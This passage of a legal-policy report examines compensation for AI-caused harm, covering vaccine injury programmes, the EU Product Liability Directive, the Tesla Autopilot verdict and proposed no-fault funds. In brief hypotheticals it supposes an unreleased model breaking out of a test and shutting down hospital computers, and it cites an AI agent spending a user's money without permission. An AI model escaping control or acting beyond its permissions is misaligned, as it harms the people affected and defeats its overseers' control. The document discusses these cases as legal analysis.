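An AI company that designs a vaccine and licenses the design to a drug maker has an even weaker claim to protection than Eli Lilly had, because it supplies no physical part of the vaccine. A patient could therefore be barred from suing the manufacturer over the design but free to sue the AI company. If the manufacturer designed the vaccine with its own AI system, the patient might have nobody to sue over the design.

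The family in the test case should still petition before suing the software company. The Act bars anyone with a pending lawsuit over a vaccine injury from filing a petition, and it does not specify who the defendant must be. Petitioners generally have only three years from the first symptom, so the deadline could pass during a long case against the company. A court might limit the rule to suits against clinics and vaccine makers, but families have lost compensation by suing first. In *Amendola v. Secretary Department of Health and Human Services* (1993), parents could not claim for a son injured by a 1978 vaccination because they had already sued his doctor, even though they lost that suit.

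The government could still sue the software company after a claimant accepts an award. Once the programme has paid, the U.S. Code transfers the claimant's rights over the injury to the trust fund, which can recover up to the amount it paid. The government would have to prove negligence or a defect. The company might also have to defend itself alone, because the Act restricts making a clinic or vaccine manufacturer a party to such a lawsuit.

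### Emergency vaccines, devices and software

Injuries from COVID-19 vaccines fall outside the main programme and go to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which covers products that the health secretary has named in a declaration about an emergency or threat. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness there either, but they usually have only a year from receiving or using the product to file a claim. They must prove that the product directly caused a serious injury, with "compelling, reliable, valid" medical and scientific evidence. The program pays nothing for pain or lawyers' fees, and health department staff decide claims without court review.

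By June 2026 people had filed 14,760 claims, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The programme had decided 8,004 of these and denied 7,855, and had paid only 90 people.

Devices can be covered countermeasures, and some software legally counts as a device. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration gave emergency authorisation to an armband that used machine learning to look for signs of COVID-19 infection. But if such a device wrongly cleared someone who then became seriously ill, the programme might refuse to pay because the virus, not the device, directly caused the illness. Scheduling software is not a device, because in 2016 Congress excluded software for administrative tasks such as managing appointments.

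The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, which governs these emergencies, could still protect the software company from lawsuits. It protects "program planners", including those who supply technical assistance to a vaccination programme, and its definition of a manufacturer extends to suppliers of services and intellectual property used to design a product. An AI company that a family could sue over a routine measles vaccination would therefore probably be immune in an emergency, except for wilful misconduct.

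Courts apply this immunity to simple mistakes. In a Vermont Supreme Court case (Carroll, 2024), staff at a school clinic mistakenly gave a boy a COVID-19 vaccine. His parents sued school and state defendants, and the court held them all immune. If a computer program had put the boy on the vaccination list, its supplier could have argued that it was immune too.

### Britain's single payment

The Vaccine Damage Payments Act 1979 pays people who are severely disabled as a result of vaccination against a listed disease. Payment doesn't depend on fault, so a scheduling program's mistake would not affect the claim. The Act has no equivalent of the American table, and claimants must show that the vaccine probably caused the disability.

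Severe disability means at least 60% disablement, which is roughly how British assessors rate the loss of a hand. The industrial injuries benefit requires only 14%. If the child in the test case were left with permanent but moderate lung damage, the scheme would pay nothing, even if the vaccine clearly caused it. Everyone who qualifies gets the same single payment, which the government set at £120,000 in 2007 and which would not cover a lifetime of care for a badly brain-damaged child.

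British families can take the payment and still sue the clinic, the manufacturer or the software company, unlike American claimants who accept an award. A court would deduct the payment from any damages.

### What is changing in the United States

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office, has wide power to change the table. The Congressional Research Service notes press speculation that he might add autism to it. Claimants would then benefit from the presumption of causation, although special masters have rejected the claim that vaccines cause autism. Opponents could challenge the change in court.

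Kennedy also dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, including those against flu and rotavirus. In March a federal court blocked key parts of the changes, and its order has stopped the new committee from meeting, according to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post from October. Until the committee can meet, an AI-designed vaccine against a new disease is unlikely to get the recommendation it needs to join the programme.

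More claimants are leaving the programme after 240 days to sue manufacturers. In one case over Gardasil, a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer, the chief special master noted that the same lawyer had filed and withdrawn about 320 petitions. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that people who petition too late cannot then sue. That could prevent a family from suing if they first discover the software's mistake four years after the injection, because the three-year deadline for petitioning runs from the first symptom, even if nobody yet knows what went wrong.

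## When a scheme refuses, can the victim recover from the maker instead?

In most rich countries, a victim whom a scheme refuses can sue the company that made the AI system without proving that the company was careless. New Zealand and Quebec bar such suits for the injuries their schemes cover. Elsewhere the victim usually has to show that the system was defective, which is hard when the software learned its behaviour. From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply rules that make this easier. In the United States, these claims fall mainly under state law, and a jury often decides them.

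### Product, defect, damage and cause

In the Law Commission's example of an infant injured by a household robot, the family would probably lose a negligence claim. In a product liability claim, they would have to prove that the robot was a product, that it was defective, that the infant suffered a kind of damage the law covers, and that the defect caused the damage.

The robot is clearly a product. A program that runs on a company's servers and only sends back answers is a harder case, because legislatures wrote these rules for physical objects. The maker of a medical chatbot could also argue that its answers are only information, like the advice in a newspaper. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though a reader had a skin reaction after following its mistaken advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours.

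To prove a defect, the family needs a standard to compare the robot with. Courts have traditionally judged a product as it was when it went on sale. If the robot has since downloaded updates and adapted to the family's home, its maker could argue that the defect developed later. It is also unclear how safe software has to be. Suppose a driving system injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but hits a pedestrian whom any attentive driver would have seen. A court would have to decide whether to compare the system with an attentive driver, as the pedestrian will want, or with the average driver, as the maker will want.

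Damage traditionally means physical injury or broken property, but software can also harm people by talking to them or spending their money. Causation is hard to prove when several decisions contributed to the harm. For example, if a patient sued over a scan that a program wrongly cleared, the maker would probably blame the hospital for not having anyone check the unflagged scans.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

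The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and settles the first of these disputes by defining software as a product. The preamble to the signed version, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), lists AI systems as an example and treats their developers as manufacturers, even if customers only use the software online. The directive still excludes information, so the argument about chatbot answers remains open. It doesn't cover free, open-source software that people develop outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

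A company that makes a product only for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. A robotaxi developer that never sells its cars could therefore be liable to a pedestrian. South African law, by contrast, may protect such a developer because it owns the fleet.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harmful behaviour. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update under its control, and it keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The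 maker of the household robot could not escape liability simply by blaming something the robot learned in the family's home.

Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as the smoke alarm mentioned in the preamble, failed to do so. The patient in the third test case could compare a program that misses a visible tumour to an alarm that stays silent during a fire. The maker could respond that, under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

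### Proving a case against an opaque system

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in a form people can understand. The company may have to compile new documents to comply. Judges can limit who sees trade secrets, but secrecy alone does not justify withholding everything.

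The directive also lets claimants prove some points indirectly:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as the court required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
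| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The second covers products that lack the logging equipment the law requires. The last was partly written with AI in mind, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. This last presumption will help most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability. It may add little in Ireland, where civil claimants only have to show that something is more likely than not.

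A cleaning robot that injures an infant has probably malfunctioned in an obvious way, so the court would presume a defect. The maker's best remaining defence would be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the maker controlled the robot. The maker would describe the defect narrowly, as a failure to recognise this infant in this lighting, and the family would describe it broadly, as a tendency to misclassify people. Courts face the same choice between narrow and broad descriptions when they decide whether harm was foreseeable in a negligence case.

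The family's chances could also depend on where they live. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, reports that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers this defence while Germany keeps it, except for genetic engineering products.

The new rules could help compensation schemes as much as victims, because insurers and others who take over a victim's rights can also use the rules. A German motor insurer that has paid a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi could ask the court for the software maker's records and rely on the presumptions.

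### Countries that will miss the deadline

The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A robot that went on sale in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless it later changes so substantially that the law treats it as a new product. An update can cause such a change, and according to the preamble, an AI system's continuous learning can too.

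By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since caught up. Its parliament scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that month, to apply from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Sweden's law will probably come slightly late, since a parliamentary committee has backed a bill with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). Austria is further behind. As of 4 December, its government had consulted on a draft but had not yet sent a bill to parliament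 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

People generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a company. An Austrian injured in January by a new robot would have to use the existing Austrian statute, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows. If that was not enough, the victim might be able to sue the Austrian state for its delay in implementing the directive.

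### The law the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people suing for negligence by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, citing a lack of agreement, so negligence claims over AI depend on each country's own law, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

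The proposal would not have helped the pedestrian hit by a careful company's taxi, because claimants would still have had to show fault. It would have mattered more for harm that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination or lost money. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive the proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called its withdrawal a big mistake. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provided a full rulebook and that Europe needed less regulation.

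A manufacturer is not liable under the Product Liability Directive if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which leaves a gap for AI that causes harm during testing. Suppose an unreleased model breaks out of a test and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The family could argue that a commercial company's test counts as putting the model into service, but the developer would have a good counterargument. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability act to cover the testing and development of AI as well. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed another advocate, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, after several incidents in which AI agents had caused trouble, some during testing.

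### The verdict against Tesla

American claimants can sue a maker for negligence, strict product liability or both. When the claim is about a design shared by every copy of a product, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Courts in other states ask whether the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect. For software that learned its behaviour, the easiest alternative design to propose is usually a safeguard around the software, such as a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road.

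The claimants in *Benavides v. Tesla* made an argument of this kind. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs human supervision. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. The claimants argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off such roads and done more to make drivers pay attention.

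Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash in August 2025. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owed only its share of the losses, and few drivers could pay the rest. Under the EU directive, another person's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so an EU court could have made Tesla pay for everything except the punitive damages. Tesla could then have tried to recover part of that from the driver, McGee.

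The case is only a partial guide to driverless taxis. A driverless taxi has no driver to whom a jury could assign two-thirds of the blame, but the victim has to prove that the driving itself was defective, not just that the company let a human driver stop watching the road.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to the electric-car news site Electrek (2026), and has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a July brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. WLF's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), from a pro-business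 legal group, argues that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to punish.

The business groups' argument about design could matter more to later victims. In *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urges the court to reject any duty to adopt safety features that are not yet standard in the industry. If the court agreed, victims of a new technology would have trouble proposing a safer design, because few safeguards would be standard yet. An insurers' association joined the Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, although motor insurers might find it easier to recover from car makers if Tesla lost. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

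### Defences and secret settlements

Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, who are the hardest victims to blame. When a user is injured, the company can argue assumption of risk, meaning that the user knew of the danger and voluntarily accepted it. In some states this defeats the claim, and in others it only reduces the damages. The defense could work against a Tesla owner who had read the warnings to keep watching the road and then fell asleep, but not against a pedestrian on a crossing, who never accepted the danger.

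The EU directive is more favorable to users. An injured person's own fault can reduce or defeat the claim, but companies can't exclude their liability by contract, and warnings alone don't make a defective product safe. Under the preamble, manufacturers should also foresee misuse caused by a user's lack of concentration.

Tesla avoided a ruling on such defences by settling with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a 2018 crash with Autopilot switched on. It settled for a confidential amount just before the trial was due to start in April 2024. Settlements usually pay victims sooner and spare them the risk of losing at trial. But settlements also keep engineering evidence from the next claimant, who may have to pay experts to find the same fault again.

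### Liability without a defect

Some campaigners would drop the defect requirement for the worst disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), published in July by a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, summarises a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm their models cause. It compares developing such models to blasting and to storing explosives, activities for which American courts already impose strict liability. Catastrophic harm means one of the following, in a single event or over any 12 months:

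- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. If several such developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. Developers could not argue in their defense that the model had acted on its own, force victims into arbitration, or use contracts to pass the cost to smaller companies. Anyone who releases a model's weights, the learned numbers that let others run it, would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, even if someone else had modified the model.

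None of the victims in the four test cases would benefit, because a single crash or misread scan falls far below the threshold. Adding up harm over 12 months might help if one model contributed to many deaths, but the bill excludes narrow tools, and a program that only reads scans would presumably count as one. The threshold is also arbitrary, because the families of 99 people would have to prove a defect or negligence while the families of 100 would not.

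The comparison with blasting is also open to challenge. A blaster sets off the explosion, whereas a model may cause mass deaths only because a criminal used it to make a weapon, and courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation. The institute would answer that developers are best placed to make the model refuse. Victims would still have to prove that the criminal could not have made the weapon without the model, for example by using textbooks.

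The institute argues that a single failure could cause losses larger than any victim, insurer or company using the model could absorb, but the developer might not be able to absorb them either. Strict liability makes the company that created the risk pay and gives it a reason to prevent harm, but only up to what the company is worth. A compensation fund can collect money in advance, and the directive lets countries use such funds when no liable party can pay.

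Opponents of AI liability rules in general, such as Kokalari, think companies already face enough regulation. The industry is divided on this. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Without its threshold, the bill would work much like Germany's keeper liability, except that the developer would pay instead of the keeper. If the rule also covered driving systems, the pedestrian in the first test case would have a simple claim. Developers would object to paying for unavoidable accidents as well as for their software's mistakes.

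### Psychological injury from chatbots

No scheme described so far was designed for a teenager who becomes suicidal after months of talking to a chatbot at home. The injury does not come from a vehicle, a job, medical treatment or a vaccine. Even New Zealand's accident scheme covers mental injury only in limited circumstances, such as after a physical injury or certain crimes.

The EU directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, but the preamble expects the damage to affect the person's general state of health, so distress alone would not qualify. The family would also have to answer the argument that the chatbot's words were information rather than a product, and show that those words caused the illness. Teenagers who confide in chatbots are often already unhappy, and the company would blame other things in their lives. The family might do better to challenge the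 chatbot's design, for example the lack of any safeguard when a user mentions suicide.

In May 2025 an American judge accepted a version of this approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design to go ahead, but not claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no appeal ruling for other families to rely on.

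### Money lost by an AI agent

A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as its manufacturer, and the directive makes it liable for injuries but not for purely financial loss. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French AI news site ActuIA, reports that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent.

If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, that person can claim the cost of recovering them, because the EU's Product Liability Directive covers the destruction of private data. If the agent spends their savings on worthless shares, the directive doesn't cover the loss, and they have to rely on a contract that the company wrote. American courts also usually refuse to award damages for purely financial loss caused by a defective product. EU banks must normally refund payments that a customer did not authorise, but someone who gave an agent permission to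 spend may find it hard to deny authorising a particular payment.

### Violence without an offender

Many governments compensate victims of violent crime, even if the police never catch the attacker. Suppose a private security robot mistakes a man walking home for an intruder and breaks his arm. Britain's Criminal Injuries Compensation Scheme requires a crime of violence, meaning that someone acted intentionally or recklessly. A robot cannot legally do either, so the man would have to show that a person did, for example an owner who knew that the robot attacked passers-by and left it running.

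California's scheme defines a crime as something that would be an offence if "a competent adult" had committed it, so people can claim when the attacker was a young child or severely mentally ill. A sympathetic judge might also ask whether what the robot did would have been an offence if a competent adult had done it, but the definition still seems to assume that somebody committed the act.

The man could sue the robot's maker, and under the new EU rules he would have a good claim. But if the robot left and nobody could identify it, he would have no maker or owner to sue. If an unknown person had broken his arm, he could still have applied for compensation.

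## Should a fund pay without asking who or what was in control?

A road injury fund should be operator-agnostic, meaning that it pays on the same terms whether a person or a machine was in control. Victims often can't find out which it was, and the answer makes no difference to their medical bills. New Zealand's accident scheme is the clearest example of such a fund. But most of the new funds that scholars and campaigners have proposed would pay only people injured by an AI system. The pedestrian hit by the empty taxi could probably claim from some of them, since no person was driving. Many other victims would first have to prove that AI was involved.

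### Three ways to rewrite a fault clause

A simplified version of South Africa's rule might read: "The fund must pay anyone injured by the driving of a motor vehicle if the driver or owner was negligent." A pedestrian injured by a driverless taxi would get nothing under this clause if the taxi's owner had been careful.

The smallest repair is a deeming rule: "If an automated driving system was driving, the company responsible for it counts as the driver, and counts as negligent if a person who drove in the same way would have been negligent." The American lawyers Totaro and Raso (2025) point out in *Navigating the future* that deciding whether an algorithm behaved reasonably is an open problem. The deeming rule mostly avoids this problem because it only requires judging how the vehicle moved.

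A human who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 26 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If the pedestrian was visible from 40 metres away, a careful human would have stopped, so the fund pays. If a parked van hid the pedestrian until the taxi was 20 metres away, a careful human would have hit them too, so the fund refuses, even though software that reacts in half a second could have stopped in about 14 metres. A legislature could compare the taxi with a good driving system instead of a human, but then claimants would need engineers to show what a good system can do.

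The rule also has to cover sudden failures. If the software freezes and the taxi rolls through a red light, the company will compare the failure to a driver fainting without warning, which isn't negligent, while the pedestrian will compare it to a driver who stopped paying attention. The clause could settle this by requiring assessors to imagine a driver who was conscious throughout. It should also specify whether the company gets a driver's other legal privileges, such as the protection South African law gives drivers from being sued by the people they injure.

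A bigger change would drop the negligence requirement: "The owner of a motor vehicle is liable for any injury it causes, and the fund must pay what the owner owes." This resembles Germany's keeper liability, and *Law Proofing the Future* considers truly strict liability a workable option for AI too. The fund would pay the pedestrian whether the taxi had 40 metres to stop or 20. The parties could still dispute causation, for example when a cyclist swerves to avoid a taxi that never touches her. The clause should also apply to every vehicle, because if it covered only driverless ones, the fund would have to establish what was driving before it could pay.

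The widest version would require the fund to pay anyone injured in an event involving a motor vehicle. Nobody would have to be liable, so the fund would also pay drivers who injure themselves. Legislatures will be tempted to exclude drunk drivers, but then the fund would have to ask who was in control. If a drunk man falls asleep in his self-driving car and it hits a wall, the fund would need the car's log to decide whether he was driving.

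| What happened | Company judged as a human driver | Owner liable for any injury | Everyone hurt is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful human would have stopped in time | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| No human could have stopped in time | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| The pedestrian was careless, but a careful human would still have stopped | Pays less | Pays less | Pays in full |
| The taxi brakes for a child and a passenger breaks a wrist | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
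| A private owner is hurt when their self-driving car hits a wall for no reason | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| A careful human driver hits a pedestrian | Refuses | Pays | Pays |

The deeming rule suits a country that wants to keep its fault requirement, because it treats people hit by machines and people hit by humans alike. But it leaves victims of blameless accidents with nothing, as fault-based schemes always have. Covering everyone removes most of the disputes, but it costs the most and changes the law for millions of human drivers to solve a problem with driverless cars. This is one reason many writers prefer a separate fund for AI.

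### Proposals for funds that cover only AI

Totaro and Raso, writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, want Congress to set up a fund for people injured or killed by autonomous vehicles. Their aim is partly to protect the industry. They argue that autonomous vehicles could save thousands of lives and still expose manufacturers to enormous liability for the remaining crashes. Victims who used the fund would give up the right to sue, though criminal and regulatory investigations could continue. The idea builds on older proposals, including one from 2018 by the legal scholar Pearl. Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe Pearl's fund as offering full compensation for injuries, paid for by a tax on buyers and sellers of autonomous vehicles.

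Manufacturers could choose whether to join the Brookings fund, so the pedestrian's claim would depend on a decision the taxi's maker made years earlier. Totaro and Raso would exclude manufacturers that deliberately break safety standards, and they leave open whether to exclude negligent ones too. Excluding negligent manufacturers would be a mistake, because the fund would have to investigate whether the manufacturer was careless before it could pay anyone.

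Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose guarantee schemes modelled on the insurance that protects savers when a bank collapses. The schemes would pay when a victim cannot win a lawsuit because the AI system's failure, or the harm it did, was legally unforeseeable, or when a lawsuit would be too complex or expensive. Unlike a bank's closure, which everyone can see, foreseeability is a legal conclusion that courts disagree about.

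For example, if the Law Commission is right that the harm the household robot did to the infant was foreseeable, the family could not use the rule on unforeseeable harm. They would have to argue that suing was too complex or expensive.

A proposed EU fund would pay for physical injuries and recognised psychological harm caused by systems classified as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The proposal began as a fund for defective AI but drops the defect requirement, because arguments about defects would delay payment. One assessor would handle simple claims, and three would handle complex ones. But the Act's categories are meant for deciding which products need checks before sale. A household robot that injured an infant might count as high-risk only if the law required an outside body to test it, however badly the infant was hurt.

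Tran, in *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), proposes a no-fault scheme for people harmed in regulatory sandboxes, which are programmes where companies try out new products under official supervision while the government relaxes some rules. Tran argues that sandboxes weaken victims' claims, because a broken safety rule is often the best evidence of negligence and the sandbox may have suspended the rule. Tran wants governments to finance the scheme because they design and supervise the experiments and should share responsibility for them.

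Governments often accept no such responsibility. Utah's law, for example, makes the state immune from claims arising from a company's participation in its AI testing programme. A patient injured during an officially supervised trial of prescribing software would be a natural claimant under Tran's scheme. The scheme would be much broader if it also covered systems on general sale after testing, as some of Tran's arguments suggest it should.

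*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three ways to handle harm caused by AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users with little supervision. The three are lawsuits, immunity for companies that accept safety audits, and no-fault compensation. A no-fault fund would only have to check that harm occurred and that it belonged to a covered category. Haykel describes several ways to combine a fund with lawsuits but does not commit to one design.

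| Proposal | What triggers payment | Who pays in | Effect on lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totaro and Raso | Injury or death caused by an autonomous vehicle | Manufacturers that join, perhaps with federal money | Victims who use the fund give them up |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | A lawsuit would fail because the harm was unforeseeable, or would be too difficult | AI companies, according to sector and risk | Victims give them up when they accept an award |
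| EU fund for high-risk AI | Physical or psychological injury from a high-risk system | The system's provider, or the distributor if the provider is outside the EU | Remain for property and financial losses |
| Tran | Harm from an AI system in a regulatory sandbox | The government | Undecided |
| Haykel | Harm in a covered category | AI companies | Could remain for the worst harm, or for the fund to recover its costs |

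In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, Tran (2025) proposes a scheme that would operate alongside strict liability for companies. Tran leaves for later research whether the scheme should add to lawsuits or replace them, and how governments and companies should divide its cost.

### Proving that AI caused the injury

The main argument against AI injury funds is that they give the victim something new to prove. A New Zealander hit by a car has to show that an accident caused the injury. A claimant to an AI fund would also have to show that an AI system caused the accident.

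It is easy to tell who or what was in control when the taxi is empty. If someone was in the driving seat, the injured pedestrian needs the car's log to know whether the software was driving. If a human-driven van knocks a driverless taxi onto the pavement, somebody has to decide whether the taxi's software contributed by reacting too slowly. In the vaccine test case, the fund could reasonably call the injection a human mistake, because the nurse didn't check the record.

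The definition of AI also causes trouble. The AI Act's definition depends on whether a system infers its outputs from what it receives. Suppose two cyclists suffer the same injury because a car's emergency brakes fail to respond. One car's braking software learned from examples, and the other's follows fixed instructions written by an engineer. The first cyclist could claim from an AI fund using this definition, but the second probably couldn't, and neither could find out which kind of software the car had without the manufacturer's help.

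The victim may also face opponents with money at stake. If accepting an award ends the right to sue, a hospital facing a negligence claim will want the fund to blame the software, while the fund will want to blame the hospital. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies don't publish everything about how they manage risks. A victim without that information would struggle to dispute either side's account.

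Defenders reply that critics confuse linking an injury to an AI system with explaining why the system behaved as it did. Tran's scheme would require victims to show the link but not to explain the behavior, which is the step that usually defeats lawsuits. In the cancer test case, the hospital's records would show that the program marked the scan as clear, and nobody would have to work out how it reached that conclusion. Tran also points out that compensation schemes operate for vaccine injuries even though causation is often hard to establish.

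Like the American vaccine programme, an AI fund could presume causation in listed situations. For example, it could presume that software was driving whenever a car had a driving system and its maker failed to produce the log. In a sandbox the authorities already know which companies are testing which systems, so a victim might only have to show that they came into contact with a registered system.

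Defenders of a fund limited to AI injuries also have a political argument. A legislature that refuses to pay everyone hit by a careful human driver may agree to pay people hit by driverless taxis, because there are fewer such victims and it can charge the industry.

The reply works well for driverless taxis and supervised trials, where it is usually obvious which system was involved. It is much weaker for a fund that covers AI in general. Once most cars, hospital records and warehouse tools contain some machine learning, nearly every injury will involve an AI system somewhere. The fund would then have to accept almost every claim or argue about how much the AI contributed to each injury. It would be simpler to have a fund that pays regardless of who or what was in control.

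A fund only for AI injuries could also be unfair to other victims. If a careful human driver and a driverless taxi each hit a pedestrian on the same crossing, the fund would pay only the taxi's victim. The justification for special treatment in vaccine schemes is that governments urge people to be vaccinated for everyone's benefit. Tran makes a similar case for sandboxes, but in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* doubts whether public money should underwrite private technology that does not clearly produce a public good. A robotaxi company might argue that safer roads are a public good, but it would have to show that its cars made them safer.

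### The EU clause on compensation schemes

Under the European Union's new product liability directive, member states may use existing compensation schemes for particular sectors, or create new ones, when victims cannot get compensation because nobody is liable or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist.

Victims should rarely reach this point, because the directive gives them several companies to pursue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the victim can claim from the company that stored and dispatched the product. If the victim can't identify any of these companies, the shop becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month.

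The clause could still matter when a small robotics company goes bankrupt after an accident. It could also help the family of the infant injured by the household robot if the maker escaped liability because nobody could have discovered the defect. It might also cover people who claim too late, since the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on sale.

But schemes under the clause are for people harmed by defective products, so the victim has to show a defect even though no company is liable for it. The clause does not help the pedestrian if the taxi was as safe as people were entitled to expect. A country could make the requirement easier to meet by letting its scheme use the same presumptions as the courts.

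The article says that schemes should "preferably" not use public revenue, but the preamble published by the Council of the EU lets each country choose between public and private money. A country that funded its scheme from taxes would therefore go against a preference without breaking the directive.

The clause is also optional, so a country can comply with the directive without creating a scheme. Countries that want a wider fund probably don't need the clause, because the directive doesn't affect claims based on something other than a defect. Sweden's patient insurance, for example, pays for a missed tumour without proof that a product was faulty. A government that wanted to charge AI companies for a fund could still cite the clause as evidence that the EU had anticipated one.

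### Unknown numbers and very different harms

A new fund has to set its contributions before it knows how many people will claim. Haykel considers the lack of reliable data a serious obstacle because the fund could run out of money or charge companies far too much. Existing records are of little help. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found that compensation followed in 65 of the AI incidents it studied, or 6.13%, which implies a total of about 1,060. AI companies paid in 53 of those cases. But the incidents included offences such as making fake nude images, so they are a poor guide to the number of physical injuries.

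This objection hardly affects a road fund that pays regardless of who or what was driving, because countries already count their road casualties. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, according to Totaro and Raso. If driverless cars reduce that number, the fund will receive fewer claims, and it will not have to predict how many of the remaining crashes involve software.

Governments sometimes create funds without waiting for data. Tran reports that 28 countries had no-fault schemes for vaccine injuries in December 2019, and that more than 130 had schemes for COVID-19 vaccines two years later. But a scheme created quickly may still work badly. The American programme for emergency vaccines has refused almost every claim it has decided.

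The harms also differ so much that it is hard to write one schedule of payments. Haykel's examples include an AI agent that spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, an airline chatbot that gave a grieving customer the wrong advice about a discount, and a smart speaker that suggested a child touch a penny to a live plug. The journalist and the airline customer lost money, while the child was unharmed but could have died.

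Insurers deal with this variety by selling different policies. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that product liability insurance could cover some failures by AI agents and professional insurance could cover bad advice, while systems that gradually drift from their instructions might need special cover. Insurers already sell AI-specific policies. But these are liability policies, so victims would still be paid only if someone were legally responsible.

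Haykel suggests starting with narrow pilots, such as a scheme that compensates people when AI financial agents make unauthorised payments above a minimum amount. That would help people whose losses the EU directive doesn't cover. Government could also require companies to report incidents, so that later funds have better data.

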